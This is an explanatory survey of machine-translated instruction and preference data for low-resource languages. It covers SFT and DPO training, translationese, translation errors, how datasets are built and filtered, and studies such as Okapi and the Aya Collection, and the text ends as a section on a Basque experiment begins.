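# Machine-translated instruction and preference data for low-resource languages: uses, quality problems and filtering

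## Instruction data, preference data and why they are translated

Developers make machine-translated instruction and preference data by running an existing dataset, usually an English one, through translation software. They use the translated examples to train language models to answer requests in languages in which people have written few or no such examples. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) describes machine translation from English as the usual source of instruction data for languages with fewer resources than English or Chinese.

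In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, and so picks up grammar, vocabulary and a good deal of factual knowledge. At that stage it only continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. Further training, called post-training, teaches it to answer. Pretraining needs only raw text, while the instructions used in post-training are much more expensive to obtain, as *LLMs for Extremely Low-Resource Finno-Ugric Languages* (Purason, Kuulmets and Fishel, 2024) points out.

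### The records

Instruction data pair a user request with a good response. Preference data contain a prompt, two or more responses, and a label that marks the preferred one. Here is an invented example of each.

| Record | Prompt | Response A | Response B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Explain in one sentence why bread goes stale. | Bread goes stale mainly because its starch slowly recrystallises after baking, which makes the crumb firm. | none | none |
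| Preference | Write one sentence thanking my neighbour for watering my plants. | Thank you so much for looking after my plants, they look better than when I left! | Your assistance in the matter of the plants is hereby acknowledged. | A is better |

Collections vary a lot in size. LIMA, an English set that Samuel and colleagues used, has 1,000 curated pairs, while Purason and colleagues drew 20,000 examples from a single English set. Preference labels come from people or from an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares responses.

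In the preference record, A is preferred because B reads like an office memo. If a translation system made both sentences equally stiff, A would still be labeled as preferred, but the reason for that label would be gone. Wrong training labels are called label noise, and the most important kind in translated data is a label that was correct for the English pair but is wrong for its translation.

### What training does with them

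Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given responses word by word. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives the prompt and assigns a probability to every token that could begin the response. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that the token in the record becomes more probable, and does the same for the second token given the first, and so on to the end. The quantity that training minimises is

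$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})\right]$$

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, D the dataset, x a prompt and y its response. The response has |y| tokens, where y_j is the j-th token and y_{<j} are the tokens before it. π_θ(y_j | x, y_{<j}) is the probability the model assigns to y_j given the prompt and the earlier tokens, and 𝔼 is the average over the records. The formula includes every token of the response, whether the phrasing is natural or awkward, so the model learns the response's wording as well as its content.

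Preference data call for a different calculation. A reward model is a model trained on such data to give each response a score, r(x, y). The standard way to connect scores with labels is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians, which turns a difference between scores into a probability:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

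The symbol y_w stands for the response labelled as better, y_l for the other, and ≻ for "is preferred to". The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 that y_w is preferred, and a two-point lead for y_w gives about 0.88. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of this probability, and so raises the score of y_w relative to that of y_l. When the scores differ by two points, the loss is about 0.13 if the label agrees with them and about 2.13 if it does not. A wrong label therefore has a strong effect on a reward model that had ranked the pair correctly.

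Developers then use the reward model to train the language model itself. They look for parameters that earn high scores but keep the model close to where it started, because a model that chases scores freely tends to find flaws in the scoring. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains on the preference pairs directly:

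$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big)\big], \qquad \rho_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$$

D is now the set of preference records. π_θ(y | x) is the probability of a whole response, the product of its token probabilities. π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and β is a positive number that sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. Each ρ is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability now and its probability under that copy, with ρ_w for the preferred response and ρ_l for the rejected one. It is positive if the response has become more probable.

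The formula comes from substituting an expression for the reward into the Bradley–Terry model. If π\* is the model that maximises expected reward minus β times its divergence from π_ref, the reward equals β log(π\*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so subtracting one score from the other cancels that term and leaves only the two log-ratio terms.

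DPO thus raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. The loss can fall even when the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. In theory, awkwardness shared by both translated responses should matter less to DPO than to SFT, because DPO subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's.

When developers apply SFT or DPO to translated data, they usually train the model on responses it did not generate itself. In on-policy training, the model generates its own responses and a reward model or an LLM judge scores them. Training then makes the high-scoring responses more probable, so the model never has to imitate translated sentences.

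### Two meanings of "low-resource"

*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) analyzed 150 papers that use the term "low-resource" and found limited consensus on what it means, with several interacting factors making a language low-resource. In machine translation, the term has often described pairs of languages. Kocmi (2019), in *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation*, gives the usual threshold as fewer than a million training sentences paired with their translations. For post-training, a language can be short of digital text of any kind, or have plenty of text but lack instruction and preference data.

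Norwegian is an example of the narrower shortage. Bokmål, a written standard of the language, has about 5 million speakers and enough text that researchers have pretrained several Norwegian models. But as of late 2025, according to Samuel and colleagues, it had no human-written instruction dataset.

Livonian, a relative of Estonian and Finnish, scores 0 on a 0-to-5 scale of data availability. About 30 people can communicate in it, none of them native speakers. Purason and colleagues had 2.6 million characters of Livonian to train on, perhaps a handful of novels' worth, all of it in single sentences. They had 114 billion characters of Finnish, about 44,000 times as much.

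The range between these cases is very wide. The web collection used in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) has 35.7 billion words of Swedish, 570 million of Swahili and 25 million of Northern Sámi.

The two shortages lead developers to translate for different reasons. A Norwegian developer could in principle hire writers from a population of millions, but translates because that is cheaper. Purason and colleagues had less choice because existing models were too weak in Livonian to write instructions directly. They translated 1,000 examples from an Estonian set, using a translation system that was itself built on scarce data. A Norwegian model also starts post-training with a good command of Norwegian, which training can preserve or damage, whereas a Livonian model starts with a much weaker command of Livonian. Results from Norwegian or Swedish therefore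 cannot be assumed to hold for Livonian.

### Translationese, mistakes and foreign content

*Translationese in Swedish novels translated from English* (Gellerstam, 1986) compared the vocabulary of novels written in Swedish with that of novels translated into Swedish. *Linguistic Fingerprints on Translation's Lens* (Porter, Ilchuk and Dombrowski) credits the essay with popularising the word "translationese", while *"Translationese" (and "post-editese"?) no more* (Jiménez-Crespo, 2023) credits Gellerstam with proposing it.

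*A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) repeats a classic example from Gellerstam. English often attaches an adjective to an almost empty noun, as in "a silly thing happened". The word-for-word Swedish translation is *en fånig sak hände*, but *något fånigt hände* ("something silly happened") is more idiomatic. Idiomatic text is not only grammatical but also phrased as a native speaker would phrase it. A single *fånig sak* is weak evidence of translation, but such noun constructions are more frequent in Swedish translated from English than in native Swedish text.

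Gellerstam's example is a trace of English, whereas Baker (1993), in *Corpus linguistics and Translation Studies*, looked for features typical of translated text that do not result from interference by a particular language. Laviosa and Liu, in *Translation Universals*, report that Baker suggested six: translators spell out what the original left implicit, simplify and remove ambiguity, prefer conventional wording, avoid the original's repetitions, overuse typical features of the target language, and use words at different frequencies from those in original writing. Translationese, in the sense that covers both Gellerstam's and Baker's work, means systematic traces of the source language and of the act of translating, in text that may be grammatical.

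Some of these traces are words that translations underuse. The Finnish word *toisaalta*, for example, means roughly "on the other hand" but has no exact English equivalent. Laviosa and Liu cite a study that found it heavily under-represented in Finnish translations, whatever the source language or genre. A reader checking such a translation sentence by sentence could miss this because each sentence can be correct.

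Baker's "universals" have not held up well as universals. The translation scholar Gideon Toury came to prefer probabilistic laws that depend on circumstances. He held that tolerance for interference tends to rise when the source language is prestigious, especially if the target language is "minor" or "weak", which bears directly on datasets translated from English. Translation scholars largely dropped the word "translationese" because it made translators' work sound defective, while machine translation researchers took it up. Jiménez-Crespo counted 35 machine translation papers with the word in their titles between 2016 and 2023, against 25 in translation studies. The scholars' objection has some force, as *Translationese-index* (2025) acknowledges that the properties of translationese are not undesirable in themselves, though they often make text unnatural and unlike a native speaker's.

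A translation error is a different fault, in which the text says the wrong thing or breaks the grammar. Kunz and colleagues give the example of "this dope watch", where "dope" is praise. A translation system rendered it as *den här knarkklockan*, "this drug watch". Developers can look for errors with quality estimation (QE), which predicts a translation's quality from the source and the translation, without a reference translation. They can also use round-trip translation, which takes a text into another language and back. The mistranslated phrase would probably come back as "this drug watch", which would reveal the error. *En fånig sak hände* would probably come back as "a silly thing happened", which matches the original perfectly, so the check would not flag it.

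Errors and translationese are sometimes hard to tell apart. English speakers say "I am a translator", but Swedish drops the article (*jag är översättare*). Kunz and colleagues list the superfluous article among the typical features of translation-influenced Swedish, yet their annotators tagged it as a grammatical error in "you're a detective". Some writers also use "translationese" loosely. One of the complaints about translationese in *Emerging trends* (Church, Li and colleagues, 2025) concerns a French test item that simply mistranslates "cream skimming" (taking the easy cases first) as *la crème de la crème* ("the best of the best").

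Even a flawless translation can be culturally wrong for its readers. If an English record tells the user to file an income tax return by 15 April, a perfect Norwegian version still gives a Norwegian the American deadline. A better translation system can reduce errors and perhaps translationese, but it cannot add local people or events that the source dataset leaves out. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (2025) uses handwritten questions about Swedish people and events, on the grounds that translated tests would not represent them properly.

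Researchers have not settled whether translated data with these faults is good enough to train a model that follows requests well and writes naturally in a language with little or no instruction and preference data of its own. Some argue that developers should translate whole datasets, both prompts and responses, and filter out the worst results, because a large amount of imperfect data is better than almost none. Others prefer native data, which is first written in the target language, and would rather mine it from existing texts or pay speakers to write it. Church and colleagues likewise advise avoiding translation where possible and spending more on quality control by native speakers. Samuel and colleagues translate only the prompts and train the model on responses it has written itself.

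## How a translated dataset is made and where errors enter

To translate a whole dataset, a developer chooses a source, splits its records into pieces, translates them with a machine translation system, reassembles the records and filters the result. Errors enter at every step, and several are unrelated to how well the system translates a sentence.

### Choosing the source and cutting it up

Machine-translating a dataset is rarely too expensive. Vanroy (2023), in *Language Resources for Dutch Large Language Modelling*, reports using OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo to translate four English datasets into Dutch, a well-resourced language. Translating about 179,000 records cost about $347. Nobody checked the translations by hand, and Vanroy warns that some may be inaccurate or disfluent.

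The choice of dataset determines which errors exist before translation begins, and a good translation will preserve any false statement in the original. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote every record in Dolly, one of Vanroy's four sets. An OpenAI model generated the records in Alpaca, and Vanroy used a version from which a volunteer had removed made-up content and empty outputs. The other two sets consist of conversations in which gpt-3.5-turbo wrote both sides, starting from questions posted on Quora and Stack Overflow.

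The source text need not be English. Purason and colleagues translated their Estonian version of Alpaca into Võro, a related language with about 100,000 speakers, as well as Livonian. For Komi, a more distant relative with about 160,000 speakers, they used GPT-3.5-turbo to translate English records into Russian, then Neurotõlge, a translation system for Finno-Ugric languages, to translate the Russian into Komi. Going through Russian makes sense because they had at least 100,000 Russian–Komi sentence pairs to train on and only about 7,300 English–Komi pairs. But the Komi records contain mistakes from both translations.

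The next step is to split each record into smaller pieces. An instruction record has at least two fields, and each may contain many sentences. A sentence can lose its meaning when it is separated from the others. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Swedish dialogue in which someone has left a purse at work and asks a colleague to bring it along. A translation system rendered the last line, "please take it with you", as "take it kindly". A human might also misread that line without the earlier ones.

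Developers also have to decide whether to translate the fields together or separately. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, always translated instructions and responses separately. This prevents the fields from getting mixed up, but the system translates each response without the question as context.

### Choosing a translation system

Older systems work sentence by sentence. An encoder turns the source sentence into a series of vectors, and a decoder produces the translation from them token by token. Meta's NLLB, which covers 200 languages, works this way, as does Google's MADLAD, which covers more than 400. OPUS-MT, from the University of Helsinki, is a collection of smaller models, each usually covering one language pair.

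A language model instead receives the text in a prompt that asks for a translation. It can translate a whole record at once, and the prompt can include rules, such as leaving code unchanged. Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, used this method for Basque, which has a fair amount of text (3.5 billion tokens in their corpus) but no large, good instruction dataset. They argue that systems like NLLB often struggle with complex inputs, such as code mixed with ordinary language. They got better translations by showing their own Basque language model a few examples in the prompt.

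An earlier Basque project, *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* (2024), used a dedicated translation system called Elia. Elia scores 19.3 on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's word sequences match those of a human translation. BLEU scores tend to be low for Basque because its words take many endings, and BLEU counts a word with one wrong ending as a wrong word.

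*Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (Shang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared both types on translation from English into the other languages of a 46-language set. The table gives two of the paper's averages. COMET is a learned score that imitates human ratings, and spBLEU is a version of BLEU that counts pieces of words.

| System | Type | COMET | spBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
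| NLLB, 54.5 billion parameters | sentence-level | 87.89 | 38.05 |
| TranslateGemma, 12 billion parameters | language model adapted for translation | 89.08 | 31.05 |
| Google Translate | commercial service | 89.86 | 42.90 |
| GPT-5 | general language model | 89.86 | 38.42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | general language model | 90.35 | 42.42 |

Every language model in the table beats NLLB on COMET, but TranslateGemma scores seven points lower than NLLB on spBLEU, so the ranking depends partly on the measure. Newer versions of GPT and Gemini have appeared since. All 46 languages are widely spoken, and the test consists of separate sentences, so the comparison gives little evidence of how well these systems translate long records or languages with few speakers.

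Many language models adapted for translation follow instructions badly, which matters when they are used to translate instruction data. In *TOWER+*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models English texts to translate into Spanish and Chinese, along with formatting rules. Their previous model, Tower v2, came close to GPT-4o in translation quality (87.8 against 89.4) but scored 3.1 against GPT-4o's 5.8 for following the rules. They therefore made translation tasks only about 22% of the fine-tuning data for its successor, Tower+. Tower+ covers 27 languages and dialects, most of them well resourced.

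Google tested TranslateGemma on 55 language pairs. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), by Google's translation research team, describes synthetic training texts of single sentences and passages of up to 512 tokens, and recommends one fixed prompt. A developer who adds rules about code or field labels to the prompt departs from the format the model learned.

Google had professional translators mark errors in the translations and weight them by severity, so lower scores are better. The largest TranslateGemma scored 3.1 for English into Marathi, compared with 4.7 for the general model it was built from. For Swahili, the scores were 4.2 and 5.2. The report counts both languages as low-resource, but each has tens of millions of speakers. Chinese scored 6.3 despite having much more data, which suggests that scores from different languages and raters should not be compared.

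For much smaller languages, the direction of translation matters. Alastruey and colleagues found that existing models can often interpret a small language but cannot write it, and translating a dataset from English requires writing it. Their own systems, built for more than 1,600 languages, interpret about 400 well and produce what they call "non-trivial" translations into about 1,200, which is a much lower standard than being fit to train on. They judged very few translations from English into Plains Cree to be good, and outputs that should have been in Egyptian Arabic often came out in Modern Standard Arabic.

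General models did very badly on the smallest languages in 2024. When Purason and colleagues translated a set of user prompts from Estonian into Livonian, GPT-4-turbo scored 5.9 BLEU, against 21.4 for Neurotõlge and 25.3 for their own translation model. From English into Komi, GPT-4-turbo scored 3.6 and Neurotõlge 31.7. Frontier models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap may be smaller now. *InstructLR* (2025) has a language model translate each instruction and write the response directly in the target language. It warns that the model needs some baseline ability in that language, or the output will be invented.

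In 2026, a developer working on Swahili or Marathi can reasonably start with a frontier model or TranslateGemma. For Livonian or Komi, a system trained on translation data for that language still looks safer. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have no usable translation system.

### Translating instructions

Here is an invented instruction record being translated into Norwegian. Norwegian has ample text and good translation systems, so the same faults are probably at least as common in smaller languages.

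| Field | English text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Correct the spelling in this caption for my wildlife blog and count its words: **A bat in the kichen** |
| Response | **A bat in the kitchen**. The caption has five words. |

Suppose the developer translates the two fields separately. "Wildlife" in the instruction indicates that "bat" means the animal, *flaggermus*. A system given only the response lacks that clue and may choose *balltre*, a bat for ball games. Each translation is defensible on its own, but in the finished record the instruction is about an animal and the caption is about sports equipment. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Translation of Multifaceted Data without Re-Training of Machine Translation Systems*, point out that labels can also become false this way. For example, if a label marks one sentence as following from another, that may no longer hold after translation,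 even if both translations are free of errors.

A language model that receives the whole record has the clue, but it may carry out the request instead of translating it. In place of the Norwegian instruction it might return the corrected caption and a word count, so the record would contain two responses and no instruction. Kim and Park (2024), in *InstaTrans*, found that this was common in translation into Korean, a well-resourced language. They took 30 Alpaca records from each of four groups (correction, rephrasing, code and everything else) and had GPT-4 score the translations from 0 to 100 for completeness, meaning whether both instruction and response were present. GPT-4's own translations averaged 69, against 82 for Google Translate. On rephrasing tasks, GPT-4's translations scored only 51.

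Kim and Park then gave GPT-4 the text as a list of sentences, required output in a fixed structure, and told it not to answer questions or follow instructions in the text. Its completeness score rose to 87. Current models probably make this mistake less often than GPT-4 did, but the paper also shows that ordinary translation scores can fail to reveal it. Kim and Park trained a smaller model on GPT-4's translations, and it scored below the commercial service DeepL on most of these ordinary measures. However, its translations of instruction records were more complete than DeepL's (85 against 80.5) and kept more of the meaningful content (78 against 72).

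Some tasks stop making sense even when the translation is perfect. A perfect Norwegian version of the caption is *En flaggermus på kjøkkenet*. The misspelling "kichen" has no Norwegian equivalent, so the instruction and the response now contain the same correct caption, which leaves nothing to correct. The caption also has four words in Norwegian, but the count in the response is still five. Chen and colleagues name grammar correction as a task that translation corrupts. Kim and Park's results support this, with Google Translate scoring 51 for preserving meaningful content on correction tasks and 82 on tasks in the "everything else" group.

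To keep the record usable, the translator would have to invent a Norwegian misspelling, such as *kjøkenet*, and change the count to four, which is closer to writing a new record. Vanroy's prompt had special rules for grammar correction and for tasks about translation, but a developer has to foresee each type of task, and there are many. Rhymes, for example, are rarely preserved in translation. A request for three animals beginning with B might have the answer "bear, beaver, bat", which becomes *bjørn, bever, flaggermus* in Norwegian, where only the first two begin with B.

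Translation must leave code, markup and formulas unchanged. If HTML tags mark a caption as bold, the system should translate the caption and keep the tags in place, but it may move or drop one. A Python program stops running if the system translates the keyword `return`. Comments in the program are ordinary language and should usually be translated, so a rule that protects the whole code block leaves them in English.

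Other text stays in the source language by accident. The translation model that Purason and colleagues trained on single sentences sometimes left sentences untranslated, unpredictably, and struggled with inputs of several sentences. Joining half of the training sentences into groups of two to six made its output more consistent.

Translation systems also change details that someone reading one sentence at a time might not notice. In an example from Alastruey and colleagues, the English translation of a Swedish sentence about a 5-euro coffee that costs 1,300 euros a year changed the euros to dollars but kept the numbers. In another, the translation changed a cucumber to a tomato.

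Finally, language models translate too literally. In *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had expert translators mark unnatural phrases and sentences in machine translations from English into Chinese and from German into English, all well-resourced languages. The translators marked over a fifth of the text as unnatural in 45% of the English–Chinese documents and 51% of the German–English ones. Asking for a natural style in the translation prompt did not reliably help, but asking GPT-4 to polish its finished translations cut its share of such documents from 43% to 25%. The study tested models from 2023 and 2024. Google has since trained TranslateGemma partly on a reward that penalises phrases a native speaker would not use.

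### Reassembling and filtering

After translation, software has to put each piece back into the right field. This is trivial if the developer translated the fields separately. If the developer translated them together, the software needs the boundary between them, which is often lost in translation. Moon and colleagues joined the fields of each record with a # sign and counted how many translations still contained it. A 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB kept the sign in only 19.47% of the German records in one dataset. Systems trained to write fluent text tend to merge the fields, sometimes with a conjunction.

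Moon and colleagues replaced # with @ as the marker between fields, which let them split over 25% more records. Adding an opening sentence that stated how the fields were related helped further. They discarded every record they could not split, but models trained on the rest still did better than models trained on complete datasets whose fields were translated separately. In ranking web pages in German, French and Chinese, average accuracy was 49.9%, compared with 47.9%. The gain is modest, and it comes from well-resourced languages and a task unlike open conversation, but it suggests that keeping the fields consistent can be worth losing some records.

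Filtering is the last step, and it is often crude. Purason and colleagues dropped every record whose translation had a BLEU score above 70 against its source, to remove untranslated text. They acknowledge that this may also remove good records, since some text should be identical in both languages. Filters based on quality estimation catch only some serious errors.

### How errors accumulate

Most comparisons of translation systems use single sentences, but a model trains on whole records. If each sentence has a probability p of containing a serious error, and errors are independent, a record of n sentences is free of serious errors with probability

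$$P(\text{clean}) = (1-p)^n$$

If each sentence independently has a 2% chance of containing a serious error, about a third of 20-sentence records would contain at least one (1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%).

| Chance of a serious error per sentence | 5 sentences | 20 sentences | 40 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 67% |
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 45% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 13% |

The last column applies to a preference record with two 20-sentence responses, not counting the prompt. A 20-sentence response translated through a pivot language also has a 45% chance of being clean if each of the two translations has a 2% error rate per sentence. For 95% of 20-sentence records to be clean, the system could make a serious error in only about one sentence in 390.

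Real errors tend to cluster, because a system that mistranslates a technical term will probably do so throughout the record. For the same average error rate, this leaves more records clean than independent errors would, and makes the bad ones worse. A serious error in one sentence may also do little harm to training if the other 19 are good. The formula therefore gives a rough estimate of how many records contain an error, but does not measure how many are useless.

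### What speakers thought of the result

Purason and colleagues had native speakers of Komi and Võro and a fluent speaker of Livonian judge translated instruction records, which is rare for languages this small. The speakers saw 20 randomly drawn records, each with its original. They rated the translation's fluency and consistency with the original meaning from 1 to 5, and reported whether the instruction and its response still belonged together. The researchers called a record acceptable if both ratings were at least 3 and the instruction was still correct.

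| Language | Translation system | Fluency | Consistency | No longer a correct instruction | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komi | Neurotõlge | 3.55 | 3.5 | 5% | 80% |
| Komi | the authors' model | 3.35 | 3.35 | 5% | 70% |
| Võro | Neurotõlge | 2.75 | 3.2 | 0% | 45% |
| Võro | the authors' model | 3.5 | 3.9 | 0% | 80% |
| Livonian | Neurotõlge | 2.8 | 2.85 | 15% | 45% |
| Livonian | the authors' model | 3.2 | 3.2 | 20% | 65% |

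In Komi, Neurotõlge did slightly better than the study's model, with 16 acceptable records against 14, even though it translated through Russian. This may be because so much more Russian–Komi data exists. In Võro, every instruction remained correct with both systems, and the study's model raised the number of acceptable records from 9 to 16, mostly through better wording. Livonian was the only language in which more than one instruction in 20 became incorrect. The study's model wrote more fluent Livonian than Neurotõlge but made four instructions incorrect, compared with Neurotõlge's three, which is no real difference.

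With only 20 records, a result of 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%. The standard was also lenient, since a 3 for fluency allows awkward phrasing or grammatical errors that hinder smooth reading. Even so, between a fifth and just over half of the records failed. The authors concluded that machine translation can be feasible in some cases but is "far from ideal for instructions".

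They nevertheless trained models on both sets of translations, and neither their benchmarks nor their human ratings showed a clear difference between the models, even for Võro. The benchmarks were small, with standard errors of around four percentage points. The translated records also made up at most 3,000 of the roughly 57,000 training records, and the rest were in better-resourced languages, mainly English and Estonian.

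## The case for translating everything and filtering lightly

Native speakers accepted far more of the Võro records translated by Purason and colleagues' own system than of those translated by Neurotõlge, yet models trained on the two sets performed about equally well. Supporters of translating whole datasets would expect this because they think a model gets its language and facts from pretraining. In their view, fine-tuning mostly teaches it behaviour, such as answering the question, keeping to the requested format and stopping when it is done. A translated record demonstrates that behaviour even if its sentences are awkward.

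Translation is also cheap, and it makes every task in an English dataset available in dozens of languages at once. Supporters add that a flawed dataset is better than none, and that developers only need to delete plainly broken records.

### What fine-tuning teaches

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. Their main evidence was that LIMA, their set of 1,000 good English examples, was enough to turn a strong pretrained model into a capable assistant.

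Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, found that such behaviour can transfer between languages. They fine-tuned BLOOM, an open model pretrained on 46 languages. Fine-tuning on English tasks alone improved its scores on completing sentences in other languages by over 50%. After fine-tuning on tasks in many languages, it also improved in languages that nobody had deliberately included in its training data, such as Thai, of which the data contained an estimated 20 million tokens. They conjecture that the models learn abilities that are not tied to any one task or language. However, these tests only require a model to give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, so a model could pass them without being able to write Thai.

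If behaviour learned from English data carried over perfectly to other languages, there would be no need to translate. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, tested this by machine-translating Alpaca's 52,000 records into eight languages. They fine-tuned some models on English alone and others on a random multilingual sample of the same total size. They gave the models 50 prompts in each of six languages. GPT-3.5 scored each response from 1 to 3, and a response in the wrong language got 0.

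The English-only models did reasonably well in Spanish and French, but usually very badly in Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese. The models trained on the mix were much more consistent. English-only models also lost the most points for replying in the wrong language, so part of what the other models learned from the translated records was simply to answer in the language of the question. All six languages have plenty of text, and the models are from 2023 or earlier.

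For Bengali and Norwegian, which were not in the training data, the English-only models did far worse than the other models when training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, but about as well or better when it adjusted the whole model.

If fine-tuning teaches style, as the superficial alignment hypothesis holds, then translated responses may teach the style of translated text. The hypothesis can't settle whether they do, so this has to be tested. The hypothesis also assumes that pretraining has already taught the model the language, which is true of Norwegian but not of Livonian.

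### Three translated collections

Researchers have built very large collections by translation. Muennighoff and colleagues made xP3mt in 2022. *Okapi* (Lai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) added preference data, and *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Aya Collection, the largest of the three.

| Collection | Size | Languages | What was translated | Translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
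| xP3mt | 80 million records | 46, with prompts in 20 | the wording of prompts | Google Cloud |
| Okapi | 158,000 instruction records per language | 26 | whole records | ChatGPT |
| Aya Collection | 513 million records | 114, of which 101 by translation | 19 whole datasets | NLLB |

xP3mt involves less translation than its size suggests. Its records come from existing datasets in many languages, such as pairs of Spanish sentences with a label for whether they mean the same thing. An earlier version, xP3, put English instructions around these texts. For xP3mt, Muennighoff and colleagues translated the instructions to match the language of each dataset. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, this raised BLOOM's accuracy with human-translated prompts by about four percentage points. Its accuracy with English prompts fell by about as much, though it was still higher than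 with translated ones.

The languages with the least data got no translated prompts, because these were made only for datasets in a single language and many African languages had no such datasets. According to BigScience's *Dataset Card for xP3*, Xhosa, Zulu, Twi and Basque have no prompts in their own language. The Twi records consist only of single sentences to translate.

Okapi comes closer to translating everything and filtering lightly. Lai and colleagues combined Alpaca's 52,000 instructions with 106,000 new ones that a language model generated in English, then had ChatGPT translate every part of each record. They decided against having ChatGPT write the responses directly in each language because they expected it to make up more facts and make more mathematical mistakes outside English. They removed English instructions that were too similar to others, but describe no filter for the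 translations.

To make preference data, Lai and colleagues fine-tuned a model on translated Alpaca records and had it write four responses to each of 42,000 instructions per language. ChatGPT translated the instruction and the responses into English, then ranked the English versions for correctness, coherence and naturalness. But a clumsy sentence in Kannada can become a smooth one in English, so the rankings are weak evidence of how natural the Kannada was. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train the language model further. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though here ChatGPT provided all the feedback.

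They tested the models on multiple-choice questions that ChatGPT had also translated. ARC covers school science, HellaSwag common sense, and MMLU academic and professional knowledge. The table gives average accuracy for 7-billion-parameter versions of BLOOM. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Test | Languages | Before fine-tuning | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 8 high-resource | 31.5 | 32.3 | 34.0 |
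| ARC | 7 low-resource | 25.1 | 24.7 | 25.6 |
| HellaSwag | 8 high-resource | 43.8 | 44.5 | 46.6 |
| HellaSwag | 7 low-resource | 30.3 | 31.2 | 32.3 |
| MMLU | 8 high-resource | 27.5 | 26.9 | 27.5 |
| MMLU | 7 low-resource | 26.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 |

In the low-resource group, Lai and colleagues' models were close to guessing on ARC and MMLU both before and after training. Only their HellaSwag scores improved noticeably, by two points. For this group, it is hard to accept Lai and colleagues' view that the results show the quality of their data. "Low-resource" here means under 0.1% of the web archive Common Crawl, and the group includes Bengali, Marathi and Telugu, each with over 90 million speakers. A later paper, *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024), describes the results as poor and notes that multilingual models without preference training outperformed Lai and colleagues' models.

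The Aya Collection has over 100 times as many records as Okapi, but the total overstates their variety, because an English record translated into 101 languages counts 101 times. Fluent speakers also wrote templates that turned another 44 datasets into instructions. Singh and colleagues warn that translated instruction sets often contain translation biases or fail to reflect cultural context, and they do not argue that translation is enough. The same project also gathered 204,114 records from fluent speakers.

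Developers still use data made this way. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) uses Okapi's instruction and preference data, three years after its release. The Basque project that used the translation system Elia trained its model on machine-translated instructions and preferences.

### What translation costs

Translating Okapi's 158,000 records would cost roughly $300 per language at the price Vanroy paid in 2023, about a fifth of a cent per record. The cost would be higher for languages that tokenisers split into many small pieces.

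Running an open translation model is probably cheaper. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) describes translating English web text into 36 languages. It reports that the 9-billion-parameter version of Tower+ wrote about 1,000 tokens per second on one A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2020. Okapi's instruction records average about 22 million tokens per language, which would take about 6 hours at that speed.

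The project's total computing time suggests a more cautious estimate. It used 3.1 million chip-hours to produce about 2.2 trillion tokens with Tower+, or about 200 tokens per second per chip. The rate is lower partly because a larger, slower model did some of the work. At that rate, translating Okapi's records would take about 31 chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, translation would cost between about $12 and $62 per language.

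The smaller OPUS-MT models cost even less to run. They used about 12 kilowatt-hours of electricity to translate roughly 700 million words, many times more than a typical instruction dataset contains.

These figures therefore support the claim that translation is cheap, at least for languages that already have a good translation system. They do not include building such a system or paying speakers to check the output, which can easily cost more than the translation itself.

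### The Basque experiment

The best test of this position is the Basque project by Sainz and colleagues, which compared translated instructions with several alternatives. The comparison matters because translated data is rarely a developer's only option. A developer without native instruction data can still use English instructions and plain text in the target language.

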